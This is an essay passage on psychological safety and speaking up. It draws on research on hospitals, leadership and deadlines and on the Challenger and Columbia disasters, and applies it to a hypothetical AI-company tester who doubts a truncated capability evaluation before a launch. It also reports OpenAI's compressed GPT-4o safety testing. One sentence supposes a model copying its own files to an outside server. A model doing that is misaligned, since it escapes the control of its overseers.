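Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The correlations below are corrected for the unreliability of questionnaires, so they are somewhat larger than the raw ones. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a person or team in the top half for psychological safety is also in the top half for the outcome, assuming that both follow a bell curve. With no relationship, the chance would be 50%.

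| Outcome | Corrected correlation | Chance of also being in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Voice (individuals) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Information sharing (individuals) | 0.52 | 67% |
| Learning behaviour (individuals) | 0.62 | 71% |
| Learning behaviour (teams) | 0.52 | 67% |
| Task performance, subjective measures (individuals) | 0.40 | 63% |
| Task performance, objective measures (individuals) | 0.07 | 52% |

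Voice has one of the weaker relationships with psychological safety in the table, and the figure comes from only eight studies. The two rows on task performance show that the relationship almost disappears when researchers use objective measures, which is a reason for caution about the other rows. Published studies of task performance also found a much stronger relationship (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19), which suggests that disappointing results were less likely to be published. Because the objective measures were of task performance, we can't tell whether the figure for voice would shrink as much.

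Objective data on voice are scarce. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covered 217 studies, all of which relied on people's own reports of how safe they felt rather than on observed behaviour.

The 0.31 figure for voice also combines suggestions and warnings. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that psychological safety relates differently to the two. Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) found that psychological safety was the strongest of three predictors of later warnings, while a sense of obligation was the strongest predictor of later suggestions. If that pattern holds elsewhere, 0.31 may understate the relationship between psychological safety and readiness objections.

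Chamberlin and colleagues also found that people who make more suggestions tend to have better job performance, while people who give more warnings tend to have worse. Supervisors often supply the performance ratings in this kind of research, so they may be marking down people who bring bad news. Alternatively, people who are struggling may have more to warn about.

Like Sherf's meta-analysis, *When is silence golden?* found that psychological safety explained much of the predictable variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy explained much of the predictable variation in voice. If a company made its teams psychologically safer, the number of comments at meetings might therefore change little, even if the few comments that people used to hold back were the important ones.

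Google made psychological safety famous outside universities through Project Aristotle, an internal study of about 180 engineering and sales teams. In 2015 the company announced that psychological safety was the most important of five features of its effective teams, ahead of dependability, structure and clarity, meaning, and impact. Google published this list, a general account of its methods and some guides for managers, but not the underlying data or a full statistical analysis that outsiders could check. Those details would have been useful here because Google's engineers resemble the staff of AI companies far more than nurses or furniture makers do. The project also studied how effective teams were, not whether engineers objected to unsafe releases.

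### What happens to patients

If psychological safety brings problems to light, patients should eventually benefit. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that tested this with objective outcomes, such as infections, recorded errors or the use of physical restraints, instead of asking staff how safe their patients were. It found only nine, with 17,926 participants, 88% of them nurses. Eight of the studies took place in the United States.

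Five of the studies found a significant relationship, but their combined results are unclear. In one, psychiatric units with lower psychological safety used physical restraints more and seclusion less. Another found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher, the opposite of what Edmondson found in 1996. These teams may have made fewer errors, or they may have resolved them among themselves without reporting them. Montgomery and colleagues drew no clear conclusion, and noted that reports of safety problems can indicate either high or low psychological safety.

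Little evidence supports the confident claim that psychological safety protects patients, but nine studies with such different outcomes are too few to show that it has no benefit for them.

The review also describes research by Jung and colleagues on staff who deliver radiation treatment for cancer. Physicians expressed the highest psychological safety, but professions with lower psychological safety were more likely to use the incident reporting system. Physicians may see no need for a form when they can ask a colleague to fix a problem, while more junior staff may find a form safer than a conversation. Or the professions may have different habits, since nurses generally report more incidents than physicians do. Heavy use of a reporting system at an AI company could mean that staff feel unable to talk to their managers.

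In a 2021 study, Jung and colleagues gave 78 radiation oncology staff five versions of a story about a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to harm than the last. Psychological safety predicted whether staff were willing to report what had happened, but its effect on reporting near misses grew as the story came closer to harm, perhaps because people saw nothing to report when the near miss looked much like ordinary care.

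### Whether there can be too much of it

Some research suggests that very high psychological safety has drawbacks. Montgomery and colleagues cite Eldor and colleagues, who found that high levels could harm performance on routine tasks, possibly because people became distracted or started experimenting. They also cite evidence from Deng and colleagues that a safer climate can weaken people's motivation to work.

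Testing an AI model involves both routine and open-ended work. Running the same 400 tasks on every model is routine, and a tester who improvises can make the scores impossible to compare. Working out whether those tasks would reveal a dangerous ability is open-ended. Edmondson made a similar distinction in 1999, expecting learning behaviour to help a team designing a new product more than one on a machine-paced assembly line. Too much psychological safety could lead a relaxed team to put less effort into checking and so have fewer objections to raise. It seems less likely to make people withhold objections, and none of this is evidence that it does.

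### Would raising it bring objections out in time?

A company might reason as follows:

1. It can raise psychological safety in its teams.
2. People who feel safer will voice concerns that they would otherwise withhold.
3. These concerns will include warnings about the next release.
4. The warnings will arrive before the release.

It is uncertain whether a company can deliberately raise psychological safety. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, reviewed 14 attempts by healthcare organisations to improve psychological safety or speaking up, and found mixed results. Only three measured psychological safety as an outcome. Two of these reported an improvement and one had mixed results. The others measured outcomes such as attitudes, speaking up in simulated emergencies or whether participants liked the course. O'Donovan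 and McAuliffe doubted that education alone could change such deep-rooted behaviour.

In one of the 14, a researcher led meetings of two newly formed project teams in a supportive style. Psychological safety developed in one team but never fully in the other. The researcher attributed the difference to how stable the membership was and whether the organisation was used to sharing decisions. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety* (Augusto, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) concluded that leaders are an important source of psychological safety but that leadership alone is insufficient. An AI company that reshuffles its testing teams before every launch might have to rebuild psychological safety each time.

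The claim that people who feel safer withhold less has the best support of the four, from the meta-analyses and Sherf's six-month study. But it applies mainly to people who keep quiet out of fear. Of the three silent doubters in Ruth's meeting, only the one hoping for a promotion is afraid, and that promotion may depend on people outside the team. Making the team safer might not lead any of them to object.

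Edmondson foresaw part of this problem in 1999, when she suggested that people reveal errors when they both feel safe and believe their team can use the information. The evidence for the second condition was mixed. Confidence in the team's abilities improved the prediction of learning behaviour when outsiders rated that behaviour, but not when team members rated their own.

Even people who speak freely may not warn about the release, because they have to notice the problem first. The pacemaker study suggests that feeling safe matters least when a problem still looks like ordinary work. Ruth's truncated test looks like ordinary work because nothing has gone wrong yet and the dashboard shows an acceptable score. It would be much easier to report a model caught copying its own files to an outside server.

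The argument has the least evidence about timing. The questionnaires cover what people generally do, and someone who often speaks up may still do so a week too late. The launch is six days away and a rerun takes nine, so even an objection made today would mean delaying the launch or releasing without the result.

Psychological safety might help more earlier in the process. If somebody had felt able to ask a naive question about the time limit while the team was designing the test, a month before the launch, fixing it would have taken an afternoon. Psychological safety is most strongly related to asking for help and questioning assumptions. The argument is therefore more convincing for small doubts raised early than for a formal objection in the final week, though no study has tested this at an AI company.

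### A candid team whose objections stop at its manager

Suppose everyone on Ruth's team would give answers like those in the table. They like each other, argue openly and admit mistakes. Ruth finally tells their manager, Tom, about the truncated test. Tom thanks her, asks good questions and agrees that the score may be too low. But he leaves the problem out of his report, because the last manager who gave the director a reason to delay spent the next quarter having to justify himself.

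Ruth's team is psychologically safe by Edmondson's definition, and a company survey would rank it among the best. Her objection also counts as voice, since Tom could have acted on it. But if only people above Tom can delay the release, she has not been heard. If Tom could order the rerun himself and hold back the score until it finished, the objection would have reached the right person and would not need to go further.

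In this case, Tom is the one who stays silent. He belongs to both the team he manages and the group of managers who report to the director, but he feels safe in only one of them. Edmondson's hospital research makes this plausible, because the climate differed between units of the same hospital. Harvard Magazine reports that she considers psychological safety a feature of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not of the whole organisation.

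Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth's team tells Tom about 90% of its serious concerns, Tom passes on 30% of those to the director, and the director relays 80% of those to the advisory group. The group then learns of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%, of the team's serious concerns. If the company got Ruth's team to report every serious concern, the figure would rise only to 24%. If it instead got Tom to pass on 60%, the figure would rise to 43%.

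Tom's kindness may even make matters worse. Ruth has told her manager and he took her seriously, so she may feel that she has done her part. If she shares the common belief that employees should not go over their boss's head, she will find it harder to do so when she likes her boss. With a hostile manager, she would at least know that her objection had achieved nothing.

The company could look for this problem by asking Tom and the other managers the same seven questions about the group that reports to the director. But that group may have only four or five members, and Tom would have to believe that the director couldn't guess which answers were his.

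## Leaders' behaviour and the effect of rank

Tom may have kept quiet about Ruth's test because of how the director usually treats people, or only because of how she treated the last manager who gave her a reason to delay. He might have kept quiet even under a very kind director, because any director would decide his budget and his next promotion.

People often use "leadership" to cover three different explanations for whether objections are voiced, heard or suppressed. A leader's general style is how they treat staff from week to week, such as whether they ask for opinions. Their response to a challenge is what they do after someone objects. The rank gap is the difference in power and standing between two people, which exists however pleasantly the senior person behaves. A company can coach a brusque director, but it can narrow the rank gap only by changing who controls budgets, promotions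 and decisions.

### Open and inclusive leaders

Most research on leaders' general style comes from surveys. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees of a restaurant chain about their general managers, and separately followed 223 shift managers for ten months. They compared openness (listening to ideas and sometimes acting on them) with transformational leadership (inspiring people with a vision). In the large survey, employees spoke up more under both kinds of manager. Among the shift managers, only openness predicted how much they spoke up once the analysis accounted for how much they had spoken up before.

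The effects were small. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary of the paper, leaders' behaviour explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the large survey (roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.24) and 2% in the ten-month study. Openness also had a stronger relationship with voice among shift managers whose bosses rated them as good performers. If that holds elsewhere, an open director will hear more from highly rated staff but not much more from poorly rated staff, even when their objections are correct.

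Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied leadership style and rank together. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. To measure "leader inclusiveness", they asked whether the physicians in charge invited and valued other people's contributions. They used only non-physicians' answers, because physicians might consider themselves inclusive when nobody else did.

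Physicians felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. Judging from the published correlations, physicians scored about half a point higher than the others on a seven-point scale of psychological safety. Staff also scored about half a point higher in units whose physicians were rated one point more inclusive. That is a large difference in inclusiveness, since most units were within about half a point of the average. The gap between ranks was narrower in units with more inclusive physicians.

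This is fairly good evidence that a leader's style can offset rank, but Nembhard and Edmondson measured how safe people felt and how keen they were on improvement projects, not whether anyone challenged a physician. Only 100 respondents were physicians, about four per unit, so the gap within any one unit is a rough estimate. Every unit had also joined a programme to improve its care, so the units' leaders may have been more welcoming than most.

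*Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up behavior* (Abousoliman and Elgamal, 2026) surveyed 288 nurses at 13 hospitals in Port Said, Egypt. Nurses said they spoke up more often if they considered their manager courageous, meaning willing to confront unsafe practices at some personal risk, which Tom does not seem to be. Psychological safety had no significant correlation with speaking up.

The nurses answered the survey only once and reported on themselves, so it can't show that brave managers cause nurses to speak up. It also counted how often nurses had spoken up in the previous four weeks, and a nurse on a dangerous ward has more to speak up about. The lack of a link between psychological safety and speaking up fits Sherf's meta-analysis, in which psychological safety predicted silence much better than voice. Still, the idea of courage suits Tom's case well, since he is open with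 Ruth but unwilling to annoy the director.

### Insecure managers and leaders who talk too much

Some managers avoid input because they doubt their own ability. Fradera (2014) describes a survey by Fast, Burris and Bartel of 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. Managers who were less confident in their managing were less likely to listen to staff and act on what they said. In a follow-up experiment, people who were made to doubt their managerial ability asked for less input and thought less of an employee who offered it. If this is right, a brilliant researcher who has just become a manager and feels out of their depth may need warnings more than other managers do but be less willing to hear them.

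Feeling powerful can also make leaders worse at listening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* describes research that Tost, Gino and Larrick published in 2013. In one experiment, 20 student teams simulated a climb of Mount Everest, and each member had different information. Beforehand, the researchers asked some of the leaders to write about a time they had held power over someone. Teammates estimated that these leaders did 33% of the talking, compared with 19% for the other leaders. Those leaders' teams reached 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

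In another experiment, teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Everyone had most of the clues, but each member also had a few that the others hadn't seen, and the team needed all of them to identify the culprit. A member who felt powerful harmed the team only if that person was also the official leader. When the researchers reminded leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute, the leaders listened more and their teams did better. A release review is similar in that everybody has seen the dashboard score but only a few have read the raw logs. If the director does most of the talking, the logs may never come up.

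These results call for caution because twenty teams is a small sample and there are doubts about other work by one of the researchers, Francesca Gino. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, recounts that Harvard, concerned about data tampering, asked for the retraction of four articles Gino had co-authored. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported that the university had since ended her employment. Gino denies wrongdoing. None of this shows that the data on powerful leaders are unsound, but a company shouldn't redesign its meetings based on this research alone.

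### When the leader is wrong

Experiments give better evidence than these surveys that a leader's behaviour changes what staff do. *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar et al., 2014) reports a randomised trial in which 55 medical students assisted with a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to ask questions, discouraged the others, and then made a mistake. About four in five of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with three in ten of the discouraged students.

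Students were randomly assigned to be encouraged or discouraged, so the surgeon's behaviour very probably caused the difference. The effect was far larger than in the restaurants, perhaps because the students had little other evidence about the surgeon. People who have worked for a director for three years have plenty of other evidence about her, and if she has punished a manager for a delay, a friendly sentence at the start of a review may not persuade them. The trial had no group that the surgeon treated neutrally, so we can't tell whether encouragement helped or discouragement did harm.

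A flatter hierarchy doesn't always help. Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, cite an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists struggled to challenge a senior doctor's error whether the hierarchy was steep or flat. In their own simulation, eight trainee obstetricians saw a fetal heart rate that called for an urgent caesarean, but the supervising doctor wanted to wait. Another trainee they knew, only a year or two ahead of them, played the supervisor. All eight still felt the hierarchy, which suggests that the role alone creates much of the rank gap.

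In interviews afterwards, some trainees said they handled the disagreement by only passing on the readings and leaving the decision to the supervisor. Others tried to make the readings sound more worrying, so that the supervisor would change the decision without an open disagreement. The boldest were ready to move the patient to the operating theatre regardless. Trainees who gave way found reasons to feel better about it. One said that the supervisor had taken over the responsibility, and another that the delay would probably have made no difference. Ruth could reassure herself in the same way by putting the number of truncated attempts in an appendix and deciding that she had done her duty.

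In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021), Violato, Witschen and colleagues tested 59 trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics. Each assisted an actor playing a doctor, who kept failing to insert a breathing tube while the mannequin patient's oxygen level fell. The actor brushed off questions and suggestions. All the students realised that the patient was in danger. Of the 59, 38 (64%) challenged the doctor directly, for instance by telling him to stop, and 21 never did.

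At some point the doctor would usually say that he was ultimately responsible for whatever happened. All 21 students who never challenged him heard this, and some backed away from the bed. But 28 of the 38 who challenged him did so after hearing it, and one replied that everyone was responsible for the patient. The actors did not use the line at random, so it is unclear how much difference it made.

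Violato and colleagues randomly varied whether a distressed relative was in the room. Among trainee respiratory therapists, 17 out of 20 challenged the doctor when the relative was present and 6 out of 20 when she was not, although the researchers had expected the distraction to make students more obedient. Most of the paramedic students challenged him either way. The relative's distress may have made the danger harder to ignore. Nobody like her is present at an AI company's release meeting, because the people a bad release would hurt are elsewhere and don't know the meeting is taking place.

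### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have mostly responded to this problem by training junior staff to be braver. Under the two-challenge rule, if the leader ignores an objection, the person must raise it again, and take stronger action if that fails too. In advocacy-inquiry, the junior person says what they see and why it worries them, then asks for the leader's reasoning. Ruth might say, "The software cut off a third of the attempts, so I think the score may be too low. What makes you comfortable with it?"

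O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed two studies that taught such techniques to anaesthetists in workshops with simulated operations. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up more after the training, while Raemer and colleagues found no significant change.

The most likely reason is that the studies made different comparisons. Pian-Smith's team tested the same trainees before and after teaching them, so part of the gain may have come from having already done one simulation. The trainees also knew they would have chances to practise speaking up, and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Raemer's team randomly assigned anaesthetists to take the workshop either before or after the simulation, which is a much stricter test. These anaesthetists were also fully qualified, and their habits may have been harder to change than trainees'. The results can't show how much each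 difference mattered.

Rank only partly explains why people stayed silent in these simulations. Only a quarter of Raemer's participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist, and in both studies people were less likely to speak up to a nurse. Nurses have no authority over anaesthetists, so something else must have held people back, such as the awkwardness of correcting a colleague or not knowing enough about a nurse's job to spot a mistake.

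Violato and colleagues tested a writing exercise. A week before the simulation, some of the students wrote about how obedience can lead to medical errors and what they would do to prevent one, while the rest wrote about a neutral topic such as a favourite holiday. The exercise had no effect. All the students had practised speaking up during a class about two weeks before the study began, yet more than a third failed to challenge the doctor. An AI company that asks new staff to sign a statement about candour should probably not expect much from it.

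### Whether to train juniors or leaders

Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Maybe I'm not that approachable* that training of this kind puts too much of the burden on junior staff. They asked 13 senior obstetricians to make deliberate mistakes in simulated emergencies, such as requesting a drug unsafe for people with asthma or leaving in the middle of a crisis. The obstetricians were to behave as they might on a bad night, without bullying anyone. They expected their teams to object, but the teams often went along with the mistakes.

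Many of the obstetricians had thought they were approachable because they were not rude. In interviews, they and their colleagues said leaders have to make themselves approachable by spending time where the team works, thinking aloud when unsure, and talking through their own mistakes afterwards. A director at an AI company could do the same at a release review by saying which result worries her most before she asks for objections.

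The argument for training juniors to speak up is that they are often the first to see a problem and can't wait for every difficult leader to improve. But courage doesn't reduce the risk they take. If Ruth learns to speak up and the director punishes her for it, the training has left her worse off. If the director instead becomes easier to persuade and less vindictive, everyone below the director benefits. Suppose this raises Ruth's chance of changing the release from 5% to 8% and cuts her risk of harm from 10% to 5%. Her total then goes from −3 to 8 − 4 = +4.

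Hardly anyone has shown that training leaders works. The obstetricians in Pack's study said they had learned something, but the study did not measure whether their teams spoke up more once they were back on their wards. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe two programmes that used videos of senior staff. In one, senior doctors described times when they had found it hard to speak up as interns, but the interns who watched did no better in simulated encounters with patients. In the other, senior staff told nurses that they expected and supported speaking up, and the nurses then discussed what stopped them and drew up action plans. The nurses' scores for speaking up improved while those of a comparison group did not, but the plans may have helped more than the video.

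Leaders may also need different techniques from juniors. In a study by Dufresne, also in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review, anaesthesia teams felt less safe when whoever led a discussion of their performance mixed opinions with questions in the first ten minutes. The advocacy-inquiry technique recommended to junior staff uses a similar mix. When the most senior person gives an opinion, others may take it as a final judgement even if it comes with a question.

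On balance, the surgeon trial and the weak results of courage training favour starting with leaders. But the trial shows only that a leader's behaviour matters when an actor or a volunteer follows a script, not that a course can change a defensive director's behaviour for years.

### Hints instead of challenges

The obstetricians in these simulations came away thinking that nobody had questioned them, but their colleagues often believed that they had. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024), in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, analysed the same 13 sessions and found very few direct challenges but many indirect ones, which they sorted into four types. Ruth could use any of them:

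| Type of hint | In the delivery room | At Ruth's company |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting discomfort | Asking the senior doctor to take over a procedure | Saying she would rather not approve the score alone |
| Asking as a learner | Asking about a decision "for my own learning" | Asking how the team chose the time limit |
| Stating facts without judgement | Saying the heart rate has been low for three minutes | Saying that the software cut off a third of the attempts |
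| Acting without words | Preparing for a caesarean before anyone asks | Reserving computers for a rerun before anyone asks |

Taylor and colleagues suggest putting more effort into teaching leaders to notice and respond to such hints, since junior staff already use them all the time. Leaders and junior staff both said they preferred hints, partly because an open argument might frighten a patient who is awake. Hints are also less risky for the speaker, so a company that accepts them may hear from people who would never make a formal objection.

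Leaders can miss hints. The obstetricians recognised the hints as challenges during the discussion afterwards, when a real patient might already have come to harm. One of them admitted that hints may fail when a leader is distracted or too tired to think properly. In Violato's experiment, the students who never challenged the doctor directly made an average of four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times. Those who did challenge him averaged three of each. The actor playing the doctor had instructions to ignore hints, so this doesn't prove that a real doctor would have ignored them. But even the two people coding the videos, who were looking for challenges, at first disagreed about whether the student had made one in eight of the 59 cases.

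The case for hints is weaker at an AI company, where no patient is listening and much of the discussion is in writing, which doesn't convey a worried tone of voice. Hints also get weaker as people pass them on. If Ruth asks Tom how the team chose the time limit, and Tom mentions to the director that someone had a question about settings, the director won't learn that Ruth is worried. Ruth could still start with a hint to spare her friend who set the limit, as long as she then says plainly that the release should wait for the rerun.

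### Founder-led AI companies

A founder who runs a company may have the final say on releases, a large shareholding and a reputation for technical brilliance. That would put the founder far above other staff in rank, so the founder's leadership style could matter a good deal. In the hospitals Nembhard and Edmondson studied, the lowest-ranked staff had the most to gain from an inclusive leader. Detert and Burris also thought that a leader's openness might matter more in workplaces that are harder to leave than a restaurant. Unvested shares could make an AI company harder to leave, although outside job offers would make it easier.

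A founder's behaviour may also affect people who rarely meet the founder. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, which is closer to an AI company than a hospital or a restaurant is. It reports that leaders further up the hierarchy, not just an employee's own boss, shaped how employees saw speaking up. Tom's fear of the director fits this finding, and the director may in turn be afraid of the founder.

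Giving the chief executive the final say on a release, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, makes it clear who is responsible. The research on obedience suggests it could also give engineers the excuse that some of Garber's trainees used, that they had passed on the facts and the rest was somebody else's job.

Other findings may not apply to AI companies. Violato's simulation lasted about a minute and a half on average, while Ruth has days to choose her words and find allies. The students could all see that the doctor was wrong, but a readiness objection is usually a matter of judgement, and the founder may be right. AI researchers are also not students, and some know more than the founder about the test in question, which could narrow the rank gap on that subject even if the founder controls everything else.

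Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how executives' behaviour affects objections at a frontier AI company. It is unknown whether a founder's openness makes any difference to an engineer four levels down, or whether it lasts beyond the first objection that costs the company significant money. Press stories about how a particular founder behaves in meetings can't answer these questions, because they seldom include the meetings in which nothing dramatic happened.

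A company could test whether speaking order affects how many concerns staff raise. Before each release review, testers would send their concerns to someone not attending. In half of the reviews, chosen at random, the most senior person would speak last. The company could then compare how many of the written concerns came up in each kind of meeting.

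## Deadlines and pressure to release

The rerun Ruth requested takes nine days and the launch is in six, so the director has to choose between them. If the launch were two months away, the request would be easy to grant. The director might approve a rerun in a quiet month and refuse the same one just before a launch, even if she is equally open to criticism both times.

Production pressure is pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals to go ahead before anyone has settled the doubts. A launch date doesn't always create it. If the schedule had two spare weeks for reruns, Ruth could have her nine days without delaying the launch. Pressure can also exist without a date, for example when a rival has just released a better coding agent and executives want to respond quickly.

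### What a deadline does to objections

The simplest effect of a tight deadline is that testers find fewer faults. Suppose each day of testing has a 15% chance of exposing a particular fault. Cutting testing from three weeks to one would raise the chance of missing it from about 3% to 32%. Staff would then fail to report the fault because they didn't know about it, not because they were keeping quiet.

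People in a hurry also pay less attention to signs of trouble. In "From Jerusalem to Jericho" (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Some of the hurried students apparently did not realize they had a decision to make. A director with forty launch tasks might likewise read "a third of the attempts hit the time limit" without realizing that it calls for a decision.

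Objecting also becomes riskier as the deadline approaches. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster ran a field experiment in 1991 with Israeli scouts who were deciding where to hold a work camp. A member working with the researchers argued for an unpopular choice at different points in the discussion. The others thought worse of the dissenter when the argument came close to the deadline. If Ruth had objected a month earlier, she might have had a 20% chance of success and a 5% risk of harm, which gives 20 − 4 = +16 on her scale, compared with −3 in the final week.

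Last, a deadline can shift the burden of proof, which determines the decision when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 10% chance that Ruth's agent is above the danger threshold. A company that launches only if the chance is below 5% will wait, while a company that stops only if the chance is above 50% will launch. The two rules lead to different decisions for any chance between 5% and 50%. A company can move from the first rule to the second without announcing it, because launching on the planned date has come to feel like the default.

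Neither experiment measured whether staff voice safety concerns. Studies that vary a deadline and count the warnings people give seem to be rare, and none appears to exist for AI companies. Most of what we know about production pressure and warnings therefore comes from accident inquiries.

### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. In its report that June, the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed an argument about those seals from the night before the launch.

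NASA had already postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger several times. When forecasters predicted an unusually cold night, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, worried that the boosters' rubber seals would work too slowly in the cold. They had a few hours to prepare their charts before an 8:45 p.m. Eastern teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida.

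Thiokol's engineers, including Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained that the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, had shown the worst leakage past a seal. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. At this point, as was normal in NASA's reviews, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready, and Thiokol was saying that it could not do so.

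NASA's managers then attacked the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, pointed out that a seal had also leaked on a warm day, so the data didn't prove that cold was the cause. According to testimony, he asked, "When do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. The engineers now had to justify waiting, and they couldn't quantify the danger.

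Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again until they saw that it wasn't working. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said the group had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason polled only the managers. Lund changed his position, and when the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line answered.

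Lund told the commission that during the evening he had started looking for a way to prove that the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of a normal review. Mulloy denied putting improper pressure on anyone and said that he had tested Thiokol's reasoning as he would test any other. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument.

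Better evidence was available that night. Of the 24 earlier launches, the commission found damaged seals after four of the 21 at 61°F or warmer and after all three of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22, or about 1.7%. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose the 61-degree line after seeing the results. But the engineers had concentrated on flights with damage and left out most of the flights without any, which hid a pattern that somebody might have noticed with another day.

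### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same records for years and reached a different conclusion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the decisive mistakes came long before the teleconference and that hardly anyone recognised them as mistakes.

The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. After engineers found some on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the seal had enough safety margin to tolerate it, and classified the risk as acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they did the same. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people find something outside the rules, examine it, officially accept it, and then judge the next anomaly against it.

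Thiokol's engineers took part in the reviews and signed the documents that accepted the damage, which makes this different from ignoring a warning. By January 1986 they were asking NASA to stop tolerating damage that they had repeatedly helped to declare tolerable. Vaughan also thought that NASA's managers were arguing as the agency always did when they demanded numbers, and that they broke no rules that night. Production pressure was so routine at NASA that it influenced decisions without anyone having to apply it.

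A run of successes makes this kind of acceptance seem more justified than it is. If a seal failed catastrophically on one flight in 30, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (29/30)²⁴, or about 44%. NASA could therefore learn very little from 24 safe flights about whether the risk was one in 30 or one in 3,000.

The two accounts partly agree, since the Rogers Commission also devoted a chapter to the history of the seals, but they differ over what would have helped. If the teleconference was the main failure, NASA needed to protect the engineers' recommendation from the managers. If Vaughan is right, a fairer meeting might still have ended in a launch, and it would have been better to stop flying when the first seal was damaged. Boisjoly's conduct is hard to fit entirely into either account. He warned his superiors in writing in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe,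 so at least one insider had stopped accepting the damage six months before the launch, when there was still time to act.

### The same pattern on *Columbia*

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, killing all seven people aboard. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much of what Vaughan had described. Foam was never supposed to come off, but it had on most flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

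Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers saw no established need for the pictures and called off the effort to get them. The engineers needed evidence of serious damage to justify the request, but they needed the pictures to get that evidence. The board called their position "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe". One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote but never sent an e-mail reminding colleagues of NASA's safety posters, which told staff to speak up if something was unsafe.

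NASA was under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this deadline had influenced decisions, including how managers treated foam damage on an earlier flight. But *Columbia* was already in orbit when the engineers asked for pictures, so taking them would not have delayed its launch and would have required few resources. The engineers still had to prove that the danger was real, which suggests that an organisation can get used to placing the burden of proof on objectors and keep doing so even when waiting would do little harm. NASA later created a formal procedure for dissent.

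Both inquiries have the selection problem common to accident investigations, but their accounts of the arguments are more reliable because dozens of people testified and many of the documents survived.

### A week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* says that employees protested. According to The Decoder, an insider complained that the company had arranged a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

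OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said the team had completed all of them on a compressed timeline and that this was not the best way to do it.

The Sun Journal reports that staff rehearsed for weeks so that they could start testing as soon as they had the model, and booked human testers in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI planned to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The company promised to allow more time in future.

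The fallback matters more than the party because, with an earlier version ready, a tester who found a fault would have been asking executives to launch a slightly worse model on the same day. Executives could grant that much more easily than a postponement. But the plan helped only with faults that a week of testing could reveal, and an advisory group with little time to read the results might miss what the testers had found. No known disaster followed from the compressed tests, but that is weak evidence that a week was enough, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the seals were reliable.

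### The 2026 warning e-mails

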